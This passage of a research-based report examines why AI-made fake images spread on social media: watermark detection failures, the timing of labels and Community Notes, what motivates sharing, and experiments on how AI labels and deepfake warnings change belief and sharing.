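However, the result depended on which copy people checked. Google's image search flagged some versions for Full Fact but not others, possibly because people had cropped, filtered, screenshotted or photographed the unflagged ones. PolitiFact, the American fact-checking site that published Tuquero's article, looked for uncropped copies before checking them with Gemini.

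EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* (2026) describes a similar problem with what was apparently the same picture. The version that circulated most widely early on looked like a photograph of a television screen, with a news ticker across the bottom. The fact-checkers found the watermark in a clearer copy, but only in small areas. In the check Euronews described, by contrast, Gemini's response was that Google's AI had generated or edited most or all of the image.

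These failures look worse than the results of Google's own tests, in which the watermark survived almost every edit. One possible reason is that viral copies go through more edits. Photographing a screen seems particularly damaging, and EBU reports that SynthID also missed a Google AI image in another photo of a screen. Other companies' watermarks have similar trouble. In July 2026, Reuters found that Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own AI images after cropping.

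Google has said that the watermark cannot show whether AI generated a whole picture or altered an existing one, so even after a clear detection, a fact-checker still has to work out what is false about the picture.

Gemini could also mislead people who compared copies within a single chat. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, found that Gemini repeated the first file's result for the later ones, so it could appear that every copy had the watermark or that none did. Google fixed the fault in July 2026.

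### How much a late label misses

Suppose the number of views a post has yet to receive halves every h hours. After t hours, the share of views still to come is 2^(−t/h), so a label that appears then misses

**share of all views missed = 1 − 2^(−t/h)**

A label that arrives after one half-life misses half of the views, and one that arrives after two half-lives misses three quarters.

A post's half-life, the time it takes to receive half its views, varies a great deal. For *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023) repeatedly recorded the views of about 5,000 tweets over eleven hours and checked them again after a day. The median tweet received half of its first day's views within 79.5 minutes.

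Misleading posts that attract attention tend to last longer. In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026) studied posts that eventually received a Community Note, a correction written and approved by volunteers. On average, these posts took 6.25 hours to collect half the reposts they received in their first 36 hours.

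A label that appears after two hours would therefore miss 65% of the typical tweet's views (1 − 2^(−120/79.5)). For a post with the longer half-life, it would miss 20% (1 − 2^(−2/6.25)), if views follow the same pattern as reposts.

| Label appears after | Views missed with a half-life of 79.5 minutes | Views missed with a half-life of 6.25 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 16% | 4% |
| 2 hours | 65% | 20% |
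| 18.1 hours | Over 99.9% | 87% |
| 24 hours | Over 99.9% | 93% |

The formula is a simplification. It predicts almost no new views between the first and third days, but about a third of the tweets that Pfeffer and colleagues followed gained more than 10% in that time. A large account can also start a new wave of views, as happened with the Maduro picture.

The formula fits some Facebook data surprisingly well. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) examined posts by US news sources and reports that 90% of engagement came within 30 hours, which implies a half-life of about nine hours. Facebook took a median of 21 hours to remove posts. The formula predicts that 20% of engagement is still to come at that point, and the researchers estimated that removal prevented 21.2%. In research from Northeastern University (2025), posts that Facebook removed had already reached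 at least three quarters of their predicted audience.

### Fact-checks and Community Notes

Professional fact-checks usually arrive too late to help with an individual post. Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024), in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, followed 135 false, misleading or unsubstantiated rumours about the 2022 US midterm elections on Twitter. Fact-checkers covered 47% of them, and the median fact-check came out four days after the rumour first appeared. By the time a fact-check came out, people had already published, on average, 79% of the posts about the rumour. A late fact-check can still help people who see the rumour in newer posts, but few of them see the fact-check.

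Community Notes are faster, although a note appears publicly only after people who usually disagree have rated it helpful. Chuai and colleagues found a median delay of 18.1 hours between a post and its note, and an average of 62.9 hours. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 15.3 hours and an average of 65.7 in a dataset that runs to 2025. The averages are much higher because some notes take many days.

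*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) reports that the median time before anyone proposed a note was 11.7 hours for AI images and 9.4 hours for real images with false captions. Raters reached a verdict on at least one note for only about 30% of the posts with AI images. The delay matters because AI images were 56% more common among the most viral 1% of posts than in the dataset as a whole.

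Chuai and colleagues estimate that once a note appeared, it reduced further reposts by 61.2%, but it reduced total reposts by only 14.9% because most of the sharing had already happened. If every note had appeared two hours after posting, the total reduction would have been 52.3%.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, used a different method and found the same pattern. They matched each post that received a note with a weighted average of similar posts that did not. Notes cut later reposts by 46.1% and total reposts by 11.6%, and speed mattered enormously:

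| Time from post to note | Reduction in the post's total reposts |
|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 24.9% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 12.3% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 0.1% |

These figures show how much delay matters, but they are a poor guide to how well an AI label would work, because a note also explains what is wrong with the post.

Other users often object long before a note appears. According to *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025), misleading posts received their first fact-checking reply after a median of six minutes, while the first note took 9.7 hours. But 79% of posts in a comparison group without notes also received such a reply within two hours, so a platform that labelled every post that received one would also label most of that group.

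AI may have shortened the wait for notes since these studies. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that X's main AI note writer produced 52% of the notes shown publicly in June 2026. On posts where other writers also proposed notes, it was first 60% of the time. The posts in the largest stream available to it have a median age of about three hours, though some are only minutes old. Even so, a note effectively needs ten ratings from people before X can show it, whereas software can read a watermark without waiting for ratings.

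### Reading the mark at upload

If X had checked Weber's picture for SynthID during the upload, it could have shown a label before anyone saw the post, making t zero in the formula. Suppose a label cuts later sharing by a fifth. With a half-life of 6.25 hours, adding it after 18.1 hours would prevent about 3% of all sharing, compared with 20% if it were added at upload.

The first few hours matter most for limiting spread. *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* models what would happen if a platform completely stopped new posts about a false story. In the model, acting within 30 minutes reduced the total number of posts by 93.8%, while acting after four hours reduced it by only 55.6%. A label is much weaker than removal, so its effect would be smaller at either time.

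Most SynthID checks currently depend on someone becoming suspicious of a picture. 9to5Google's *Google is adding AI detection for photos, videos, and audio* reports that people had used Google's checking tools 50 million times by May 2026, but each check mainly informs the person who ran it. An automatic check would also inform people who had no doubts about the picture, who are the most likely to be fooled.

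One check at upload would not be enough, because every new copy is a new file. When someone uses X's repost button, followers see the original post along with any label on it. But if someone saves or screenshots the picture and uploads it to Facebook, Meta receives a file with no record of what X found. Each platform therefore has to check every upload, or find a way to recognise pictures that someone has already checked.

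Copies of a fake picture can still mislead people long after it is first debunked. Another AI picture, which appeared to show Maduro in his New York jail cell, circulated in January 2026, and the fact-checking site Colombia Check exposed it that month. Taiwanese media published it as real in March. Annie Lab (2026) then ran SynthID's detector on copies from X and from the news reports, and found the watermark again.

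Matching similar pictures could save some of this repeated work. Slaughter and colleagues note that X now automatically attaches an existing Community Note to other posts with the same image. Similarly, a platform that found SynthID in a clean copy of the Maduro picture could also label blurred or tilted copies in which the detector found nothing. It would need to match carefully, because a loose match could put the label on a real photograph of a similar scene. The match would also help only on that platform unless companies shared their results.

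## Why people pass a post on

A label that appears in time reduces sharing only if it gives people a reason not to share. Lisinska objected to watermarking on the grounds that an AI label cannot counteract confirmation bias. The evidence partly supports a stronger claim, that people share whatever appeals to them or suits their side and hardly care whether it is true. Emotion and politics clearly affect what people share, but so does whether they believe it, and reminding them to think about accuracy makes them slightly more careful.

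### Confirmation bias, partisan sharing and inattention

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla all share the fake picture of the collapsed bridge. Anna believes it because she has long thought that the mayor neglects the roads. Ben suspects it is fake, but he dislikes the mayor and shares it because it makes the mayor look bad. Carla has no opinion of the mayor. The picture startles her and she shares it without wondering whether it is real, although she would have had doubts if somebody had asked.

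Only Anna shows confirmation bias, the tendency to look for, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. The bias influences what she believes, and through that what she shares. Ben is engaging in partisan sharing, which means passing something on because it helps one's side, whether or not it is true. Carla is just not paying attention.

Researchers often can't tell which of these motives people had just from what they shared. If Democrats mostly share news that flatters Democrats, they might believe it too easily, like Anna, or find it useful, like Ben. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, allows for both. In its model, seeing misinformation can make people believe it and therefore share it, but people may also share things they know are false because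 they expect social rewards or find them interesting or entertaining.

The difference matters because an AI label should affect each motive differently:

| Why someone shares the fake | What an AI label should do |
|---|---|
| They did not think about accuracy | Raise the question, and so prevent some sharing |
| They believe it because it fits their views | Help if they accept the label, though they may still believe the underlying claim |
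| They want to help their side | Very little, unless sharing a known fake would embarrass them |
| They find it funny or striking | Very little, since the picture is just as funny or striking with a label |
| They share out of habit | Very little, unless the label interrupts them |

### Novelty and emotion

*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), the best-known study of how false news spreads, examined stories on Twitter from 2006 to 2017 that six fact-checking organisations had investigated. About 3 million people had spread these stories in roughly 126,000 chains of retweets. Users were 70% more likely to retweet a false story than a true one, even after accounting for the original poster's number of followers, activity, account age and verified status. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people.

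To find out why, the researchers compared the stories with tweets that about 5,000 users could have seen in the previous 60 days. The false stories differed more from those tweets than the true stories did, and drew replies that expressed more surprise and disgust. This fits the idea that people like to pass on something new, but the researchers did not claim that novelty caused the retweets.

Fact-checkers may choose unusual stories, which could have distorted the comparison. The researchers had students check another 13,240 chains that no fact-checking organisation had covered, and found nearly the same pattern. Automated accounts did not explain the pattern either, because they sped up true and false stories about equally.

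A 2021 analysis led by Juul, quoted in *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022), concluded that true and false news spread by similar mechanisms and differ mainly in "basic infectiousness", or how readily each person passes them on. This would not change the 70% figure, but it suggests that false news spreads further because it is often more shareable, and that an equally appealing true story might spread just as far.

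Outrage is one reason people pass a post on. In *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024) define outrage as a mixture of anger and disgust at a perceived moral wrong. They analysed more than a million links on Facebook and about 44,500 tweets, and found that unreliable news sources consistently provoked more outrage than trustworthy ones. On Twitter, the odds that replies contained outrage were on average 1.86 times as high for links to unreliable sources as for links to trustworthy ones.

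The researchers then ran an experiment to test whether outrage causes sharing. They showed 730 Americans a mix of true and false headlines, some chosen to provoke outrage, and asked how likely they were to share each one. People were more willing to share the headlines chosen to provoke outrage (estimated effect 0.25, 95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.40), and the researchers found no sign that this depended on whether the headlines were true. Another 745 people rated the headlines' accuracy. They could tell true from false to some extent, and outrage had no detectable effect on how well they did.

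Outrage seems to increase sharing without making people worse at spotting falsehoods. McLoughlin and colleagues suggest that people who get caught sharing a false story can say they only meant that it was "outrageous if true". They also found that Facebook users were more likely to share a link without opening it if it angered people, but the same was true of links that drew other emotional reactions.

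The Facebook and Twitter analyses classified each link by its publisher, so they counted accurate articles from unreliable sites as misinformation. The experiments avoided this problem by using individually fact-checked headlines, but neither the analyses nor the experiments tested AI-generated images.

### Agreement with one's side

*Partisan Polarization Is the Primary Psychological Motivation behind Political Fake News Sharing* (Osmundsen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) linked survey answers from about 2,300 American Twitter users to their tweets. Three of the researchers summarise the results in Brookings' *How partisan polarization drives the spread of fake news*. The users posted 2.7 million tweets, of which 85,344 linked to national news sites. Only 3,269 of those (3.8%) linked to sites with a history of publishing fake news.

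People who said they disliked the opposing party were much more likely to share fake news, especially if they were Republicans. Political knowledge and a habit of careful reasoning made little difference. The same feelings also predicted sharing of mainstream news, so people seemed to treat fake news as more material to use against their opponents. The researchers suspect that Republicans shared more of it partly because mainstream outlets published fewer negative stories about Democrats.

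The study is good evidence that politics drives sharing, but it only matched tweets to publishers, so it doesn't show whether users believed the articles they shared.

The results are also correlations, and an experiment that tried to change partisan dislike directly did not reduce false sharing. In *The Effects of Accuracy Salience and Affective Polarization on Truth Discernment* (Calianos, Byles and colleagues, 2021), 785 Americans played a money game with an imaginary supporter of the other party, who gave them either $8 in each round or nothing. Those who received money then disliked the other party less, but were no less willing to share false headlines. However, the game reduced dislike by only about 0.15 to 0.17 standard deviations, so a larger reduction might have had an effect.

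In the same experiment, people rated their willingness to share headlines that suited their party about one point higher, on a six-point scale, than their willingness to share other headlines. The gap was roughly the same for false headlines as for true ones.

People also share more partisan news when they think their audience agrees with them, according to a study of 1,308 Twitter users and two online experiments reported in *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media* (Marie and Petersen, 2025). A label may matter less to someone like Ben than what his friends will think of him for ignoring it.

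Some people defend sharing a picture even after learning it is fake. In October 2024, after Hurricane Helene, Amy Kremer, a member of the Republican National Committee, posted a picture on X of a crying girl holding a puppy in a boat. When other users pointed out that AI had made it, Kremer replied that she did not know where the picture came from and that it did not matter. She left it up because she felt it represented the pain people were really going through. By then she would have learned nothing new from an AI label, although other people who saw her post still could have.

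### Habit and platform rewards

People may also share with little motive. Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased*, argue that likes and comments reward people for sharing until it becomes automatic, and that seeing a feed is then enough to prompt them to share. In their experiments, Facebook users saw 16 headlines and decided whether to press a simulated share button under each.

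The 15% of participants with the strongest sharing habits accounted for 30% to 40% of the false headlines shared. In one experiment, people with strong habits shared 26% of the false headlines, while those with weaker habits shared 3%. People with strong habits also shared more headlines that went against their own politics, which partisan loyalty would not explain.

However, the study has serious problems. In 2025, Transparent Replications' *Report #12* described an attempt to reproduce its second experiment from the original data. The reviewers found that:

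- one of the four questions about sharing habits asked about reading news by mistake
- nobody had checked the quality of the online participants' answers
- most of the reported percentages were a statistical model's predictions, not direct counts
- the "weak habit" group could not exist, because its members would have needed a score below the bottom of the scale

The reviewers also could not reproduce many of the numbers, and they found some of the same faults when they looked briefly at the other experiments. They did not collect new data, and they acknowledge that the findings could still be true. Ceylan and colleagues dispute how serious many of the faults are. It seems reasonable to accept that frequent sharers share a disproportionate amount of false content, but not to rely on the exact percentages.

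If a few people do much of the sharing, a label's average effect on individuals could be a misleading guide to its effect on total sharing. Suppose 15% of users make 40% of the false shares and ignore labels, while everyone else makes 20% fewer false shares. The average reduction per user is then 17%, but total false shares fall by only 12%.

AI fakes may depend less on repeat posters than other fakes do. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) studied misleading posts on X that had received a Community Note. Accounts that posted AI fakes averaged 1.44 such posts in the data, compared with 2.43 for accounts that posted other kinds. These figures cover only the original posters, not the people who reposted them. Still, they suggest that acting only against known repeat offenders would miss many AI fakes.

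Platforms reward some creators with money as well as attention. In Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*, 81% of the low-credibility YouTube channels that were eligible to earn money appeared to be doing so, not far below the 90% for credible channels. Rewards could also encourage accurate sharing. Ceylan and colleagues report that people rewarded for accuracy formed sharing habits that were more sensitive to the truth.

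### Inattention to accuracy

Gordon Pennycook and colleagues argue that people often share false news because they don't stop to think about accuracy while scrolling, even though they care about it. If so, a brief reminder about accuracy should help, and an AI label might serve as one.

Calianos and colleagues tested such a reminder in the same experiment as the money game. Half the participants first judged whether a single headline was accurate. Everyone then rated how likely they were to share a series of true and false headlines about the 2020 US election. The reminder widened the gap in ratings between true and false headlines by 0.14 points on the six-point scale. This effect was real but small, about a seventh the size of the effect of a headline's political slant.

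The result was also fragile. The gap widened because people became slightly more willing to share true headlines and slightly less willing to share false ones, but neither change was statistically significant by itself. The reminder worked mainly on people with little desire to cause disorder. It had no effect in a broader sample that included people who do not share political content.

Other researchers have also had trouble finding a large effect. Calianos and colleagues describe a 2021 study that repeated one of Pennycook's earlier experiments and found an effect about half as large. Pennycook and David Rand responded that the effect holds up when many studies are combined.

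Ceylan and colleagues tried a much stronger reminder, asking participants to judge the accuracy of all 16 headlines before deciding which to share. This cut sharing of false headlines from 13% to 9% and barely changed sharing of true ones. The reminder's effect on habitual sharers did not clearly differ from its effect on everyone else, so it may have helped both groups. As Transparent Replications points out, the results therefore don't support the researchers' conclusion that thinking about accuracy did not deter habitual sharers.

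Belief seems to affect sharing. *The illusory truth effect leads to the spread of misinformation* reports that people are more willing to share a claim they have seen before, apparently because repetition makes it seem more accurate. This supports labelling a fake before people have seen it several times.

*No one is immune to misinformation* surveyed subscribers to a fact-checking newsletter, who worry a good deal about misinformation. Still, 24% of them were willing to share something that might be false, and 31% had shared something they later found out was false. When asked why they shared claims they were unsure of, about 37% said the claim seemed interesting, 12% mentioned entertainment, and 38% wanted a second opinion on whether it was true. A label on the bridge picture would give that last group part of the answer before they shared it.

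All these experiments measure what people say they would share, which can differ greatly from what they do share. In *Who shares fake news on social media?*, a study in sub-Saharan Africa, people read a false article about vaccines and infertility. About 52% said they were willing to share it on Facebook, but when they had the chance immediately afterwards, only 14% did. Experiments can still show whether a reminder or a label makes a difference, as long as stated and actual sharing tend to rise and fall together. Calianos and colleagues cite earlier research that found they do.

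### How ranking multiplies small differences

Platforms decide which posts to show people partly by how many likes, replies and reposts each post gets. If outrage makes people slightly more likely to share the bridge picture, the platform may show it to more people, some of whom will share it.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Let p be the chance that a viewer shares a post, and v the number of new viewers that each share brings. Each viewer then leads to R = p × v further viewers on average. If N people see the original post and R is below 1, then

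**total shares = p × N / (1 − R)**

Suppose each share of a post leads to an average of 0.9 further shares (R = 0.9). If ranking showed each share to 10% more people, R would rise to 0.99 and the post would collect ten times as many shares. A small advantage in appeal can produce a very large difference in reach in the same way, though real posts would gain less because they eventually run out of interested viewers.

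The same arithmetic shows how far e, the fall in a post's total sharing, could exceed a label's effect on one viewer. Suppose a label makes each viewer 20% less likely to share a post:

| Further viewers per viewer before the label (R) | Fall in total shares |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 71% |

These figures assume that the label is there from the start and everyone sees it. The benefit would be largest for posts that spread from person to person, and small for posts that get most of their views directly from a large account's followers.

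When platforms rank posts by engagement, objecting to a fake can also help spread it. Berkman Klein Center's *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (2024) quotes a warning that algorithms may promote an article that provokes outrage even when users are angry because the article contains misinformation. Someone who replies "This is AI" to the bridge picture might therefore help it reach more people.

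William Brady, who worked with McLoughlin on the outrage study, blames both human psychology and algorithms. But the researchers still hoped to isolate the effect of the algorithms, according to *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online, new Northwestern study suggests* (Northwestern University, 2024). It is also hard to say how much ranking contributes to the engagement advantage of low-credibility accounts, because their followers may be more enthusiastic. On X, that advantage grew from about four times to ten times between Science Feedback's two measurements.

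### Whether AI fakes spread further

AI fakes seem to attract more attention than other misleading posts, at least on X. Drolsbach and colleagues analysed 82,076 posts from January 2023 to January 2025 that had received a Community Note rated helpful. They used a language model to classify the posts from their notes, and 6,024 of them, about 7%, were labelled as containing AI-generated content. On average, these received 17% more reposts, 48% more likes and 40% more views than the rest.

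Some of that difference came from the accounts, topics and formats involved. After adjusting for these, the researchers found that AI fakes received 16% more reposts, 19% more likes and 12% more views. Whether a post had an image or video mattered more for reposts than whether AI had made it. Misleading posts with an image received 30% more reposts than those without any media, and those with a video received 46% more.

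Misleading pictures attracted attention well before generative AI became common. *Understanding the Use of Fauxtography on Social Media* (2020) found that posts with manipulated or misrepresented images got more engagement than posts by the same users with ordinary images or no image.

AI fakes also differ in subject and tone, according to Drolsbach and colleagues:

| | AI-made misleading posts | Other misleading posts |
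|---|---|---|
| About entertainment | 18.7% | 9.9% |
| About politics | 38.8% | 46.9% |
| About health | 3.8% | 11.2% |
| Negative in tone | 60.6% | 72.3% |
| Rated hard to believe | 76.8% | 61.5% |

The low share of health posts shows how much platforms can differ, since health was the main subject of AI fakes on TikTok and YouTube.

A language model rated more than three quarters of the AI fakes as hard to believe. Posts it rated more believable also tended to get fewer likes and views, which supports the idea that appeal matters more than plausibility. But the researchers had told the model that every post had been flagged as misleading, a warning that someone scrolling through a feed doesn't get. Human coders largely agreed with the model when they compared pairs of posts, but this shows only which post in each pair seemed more believable, not how many viewers either one fooled.

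Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI images were 56% more common among the most viral posts with Community Notes than in the whole dataset, and AI videos were 25% more common. Real pictures and videos with false captions were slightly less common among the most viral posts.

That measure of popularity adds up likes, reposts and replies. It mostly reflects likes, which outnumbered reposts by about seven to one in the posts Drolsbach and colleagues studied. Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI fakes attracted many likes relative to their reposts and replies, while miscaptioned pictures and videos prompted relatively more reposting and discussion. AI fakes may therefore have a smaller advantage in sharing than in overall popularity.

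AI-generated images are still a minority of the most popular misleading images. They made up about 16% of the images in the dataset, so a 56% excess among the most viral 1% implies that they are roughly a quarter of that group. By the same calculation, real images with false captions make up more than half of it.

Both studies include only posts that somebody thought worth correcting, so they could miss AI fakes that nobody questioned. Those fakes may be more believable than the ones in the data, and a label would tell their viewers more.

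## What an AI label does to belief in a post and to its sharing

An AI label could make people doubt the bridge picture without making them less willing to share it. Wittenberg and colleagues found something close to this in two experiments with 7,579 Americans in October and December 2023.

### Two experiments with misleading AI images

Each participant saw one social media post containing an AI-generated image that had circulated online and that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. The first experiment used 14 of these posts and the second used 29, featuring politicians, celebrities and religious leaders, among others. Some participants saw the post without a label, and the rest saw it with a label in a small banner below the image.

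Participants first rated how likely they were to share the post, like it, comment on it or look for more information. They then did another task to take their minds off the post, and finally rated how much they believed its main claims.

The first experiment tested the labels "AI-Generated", "Artificial", "Manipulated" and "False", which were modelled on policy language and labels already in use. In the second, each label was a banner that described the image as "generated using artificial intelligence" or as "edited or digitally altered", warned that it "could mislead people", or combined the warning with one of those descriptions.

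The researchers report the effects in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much people's answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them lie within one SD of the average. On that curve, if a label lowers belief by 0.14 SD, about 56% of people who saw no label would believe the post more than the average person who saw the label. On a five-point scale with an SD of 1.2 points, the change would be about a sixth of a point.

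| Experiment | Label | Change in belief (SD) | Change in willingness to share (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | "AI-Generated" | −0.14 | −0.04 |
| First | Average of "Artificial", "Manipulated" and "False" | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| Second | AI-generated only | −0.23 | −0.07 |
| Second | Altered only | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Second | Average of the three labels with "could mislead people" | −0.28 | −0.13 |

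The averages, and the belief figures for the second experiment, are calculations from the published results that assume groups of equal size.

Every label lowered belief. The largest drop, a modest 0.34 SD, came from the banner that described the image as both AI-generated and potentially misleading. This was somewhat less than the sum of the two descriptions' separate effects, though the difference could be due to chance.

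The AI label had much less effect on sharing. The effect was not statistically significant in either experiment (95% confidence intervals of −0.15 to 0.08 SD in the first and −0.18 to 0.04 SD in the second). The label also didn't clearly change liking, commenting or looking for more information. In the first experiment, each of the other three labels reduced sharing, liking and looking for information.

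A gap between belief and sharing is plausible, since people like Ben share posts for reasons other than accuracy.

Participants in the experiments only reported what they would do, and each saw one post instead of scrolling through a feed. Some said they had not noticed the banner at first, and people would probably miss it more often on a phone.

The data are also three years old, from a time when many Americans knew little about generative AI. The effect on belief does not seem to have disappeared since then. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, found that labels made Instagram-style images seem less authentic to people in Germany. But people may pay less attention to AI labels once they see them every day.

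### Process-based and harm-based wording

These results support using harm-based or combined labels to reduce sharing. One plausible explanation is that "AI-generated" also applies to jokes and digital art, so the label gives people no particular reason not to share. A warning that a picture could mislead people implies that sharing it might do harm, or at least make the sharer look foolish.

The advantage is not firmly established, though. In the second experiment, the gap between the AI label and the others was much smaller, and many of the effects on engagement were no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

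A longer label may not help either. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, showed AI images with labels at three levels of detail to 105 participants, nearly all undergraduates. The shortest label said only that the image was AI-generated. The next also described the image and named the AI model, and the longest added that the image might not accurately represent real events. People found the longest label clearest and most informative, but it made no detectable difference to whether they believed the images or would share them.

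That seems to count against harm-based wording, but the study is weak evidence about fake content. It used six images of subjects such as mountains, animals and protests, not known misinformation, and it had no unlabelled AI images for comparison.

AI labels do better at telling people how content was made. In Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, participants found the AI label more helpful for this than "False" (by 0.38 SD) or "Misleading" (by 0.65 SD). *Labeling Synthetic Content* tested ten label designs on 911 people and found that labels made them more likely to think AI had made or edited a post, though how much they trusted the label depended on its design.

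The label that reduces sharing more is also harder for platforms to automate, because they cannot tell from a watermark whether a post is misleading.

### Videos that people know are fake

Even people who accept that a video is fake may still use it as evidence. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) used deepfakes made for its three experiments, so that nobody could have seen them before. In the first two, a fictional local official called John Carter appeared to admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer appeared to confess to eating meat.

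Before the video, some participants read a warning that it had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video", followed by an explanation of deepfakes. After the video, everyone rated whether the person was guilty on a scale from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), where 0 meant "impossible to say". Someone whose only evidence was a fake confession should presumably have chosen 0.

Participants also explained their answers. The table shows how many thought the person was guilty and gave the video as a reason.

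| Group | First experiment (bribe) | Second experiment (bribe) | Third experiment (eating meat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the deepfake without a warning | Not tested | 86% | 88% |
| Saw it after the specific warning | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Saw it after a warning and believed it was fake | 54% | 45% | 50% |
| Saw a version with noise over the confession | 12% | 10% | Not tested |

In the second experiment, the third row also includes people who read only a general warning that deepfakes exist.

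In the second experiment, the specific warning removed roughly 60% of the deepfake's influence on guilt ratings. The average rating was 2.14 among people who saw the video without a warning, 0.62 among those who read the specific warning, and −0.29 among those who could not hear the confession. But about half the people who believed that the video was fake still relied on it.

Many participants also seemed to rely more on what they saw in the video than on the warning. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned participants thought the video was a deepfake. Of those 52, 62% cited something in the video itself, such as visual flaws, and only 42% cited the warning. If that is typical, warnings may convince fewer people as deepfakes lose their visible flaws.

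Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge a good objection to these experiments. John Carter does not exist, so participants may have treated his confession as part of the story, just as a cinema audience accepts that a character is a murderer while knowing the film is fiction. If so, the experiments exaggerate how far people would rely on a known fake of a real person. The groups were also small. In the second experiment, only 34 people saw the deepfake after the specific warning.

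Group size was less of a problem in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), which reported two experiments with 1,250 British participants each. People read about a hit-and-run crash, and most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. The warning went further than an ordinary AI label because it described the content as "likely to be false". It reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but people who read it still thought him guiltier than people who had seen no video did.

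In the second experiment, some participants were also told that the witness was a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. Even combined with the warning, this description removed only about half of the deepfake's effect. The story was again invented, so the objection about fiction still applies.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that a warning leaves a gap in people's understanding of what happened. For example, they don't know who was driving if the politician wasn't. They may keep using the false accusation because they have nothing to replace it with. If so, a label on the bridge picture should work better with a current photograph of the intact bridge, although these experiments did not test that kind of correction.

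Studies that use real politicians avoid the problem of fictional characters. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment by Michael Hameleers and colleagues with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi apparently sympathising with the Capitol rioters, and the Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme anti-immigrant speech.

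Participants found the deepfakes much less believable than genuine speeches, but still thought less of the politicians after watching. This effect was strongest among people who had supported the politician beforehand. A point-by-point fact-check straight after the video made people believe the video even less, but did not repair the politician's reputation.

The researchers questioned participants again two and five days after the first survey, and most of the harm had gone by the last round. Even short-lived harm could matter if a fake were released the day before an election. Seeing the video twice made the harm worse among the Americans. The experiment took place in 2021 and used voice actors and video with some visible glitches, so it may understate the harm a better fake could do.

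A more thorough correction may work better than a label. In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), homemade political deepfakes gave some people false memories of invented scandals and, in some cases, reduced their intention to vote for the politician by up to 20%. A follow-up with 300 people found no lasting effect on beliefs or memories after the researchers explained the deception. The deepfakes were not consistently more effective than the same misinformation in plain text.

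### Labels on written arguments

Labels seem to affect the persuasiveness of text even less. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a policy. They told some that an expert AI model had written it and others that a human policy expert had, and did not mention an author to the rest.

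The arguments moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the participants who saw a label, 92% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on their views of the policy, their willingness to share the argument or their judgement of its accuracy. The word "expert" may have made AI authorship sound more impressive than an ordinary label would. The researchers also chose less polarised topics, such as paying college athletes and importing medicines, according to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025).

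*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) found that an AI label made readers rate an article as slightly less accurate. In mid-2024, 3,861 British adults saw an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. Adding a statement that ChatGPT had generated the article lowered its accuracy rating by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. The statement also slightly reduced interest in the policy but did not change support for it.

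Half the participants first read a short introduction to generative AI. The results imply that the label lowered accuracy ratings by about 0.24 points among those who had not read it, but by only 0.08 among those who had. The label may therefore have worked partly because AI was unfamiliar, which is another reason to be cautious about results from 2023 and 2024.

Other studies of text have had mixed results. Wittenberg and colleagues cite research in which an AI label made people less willing to share news headlines, while The Debrief reports an experiment in which labels made false science posts seem more credible.

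These findings do not transfer easily to pictures. Readers can judge an argument for paying college athletes on its merits, whoever wrote it, but the fake bridge picture serves as evidence that something happened, and it loses most of that value if AI made it. A label should therefore matter more for a picture of an event than for an argument, although the deepfake experiments show that people do not always discard the evidence.

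### Likes and shares on creators' posts

Research on ordinary social media posts seems to contradict the finding that AI labels barely affect engagement. *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) compares how people responded to TikTok posts before and after the platform began requiring creators to disclose AI-generated content, and also reports online experiments.

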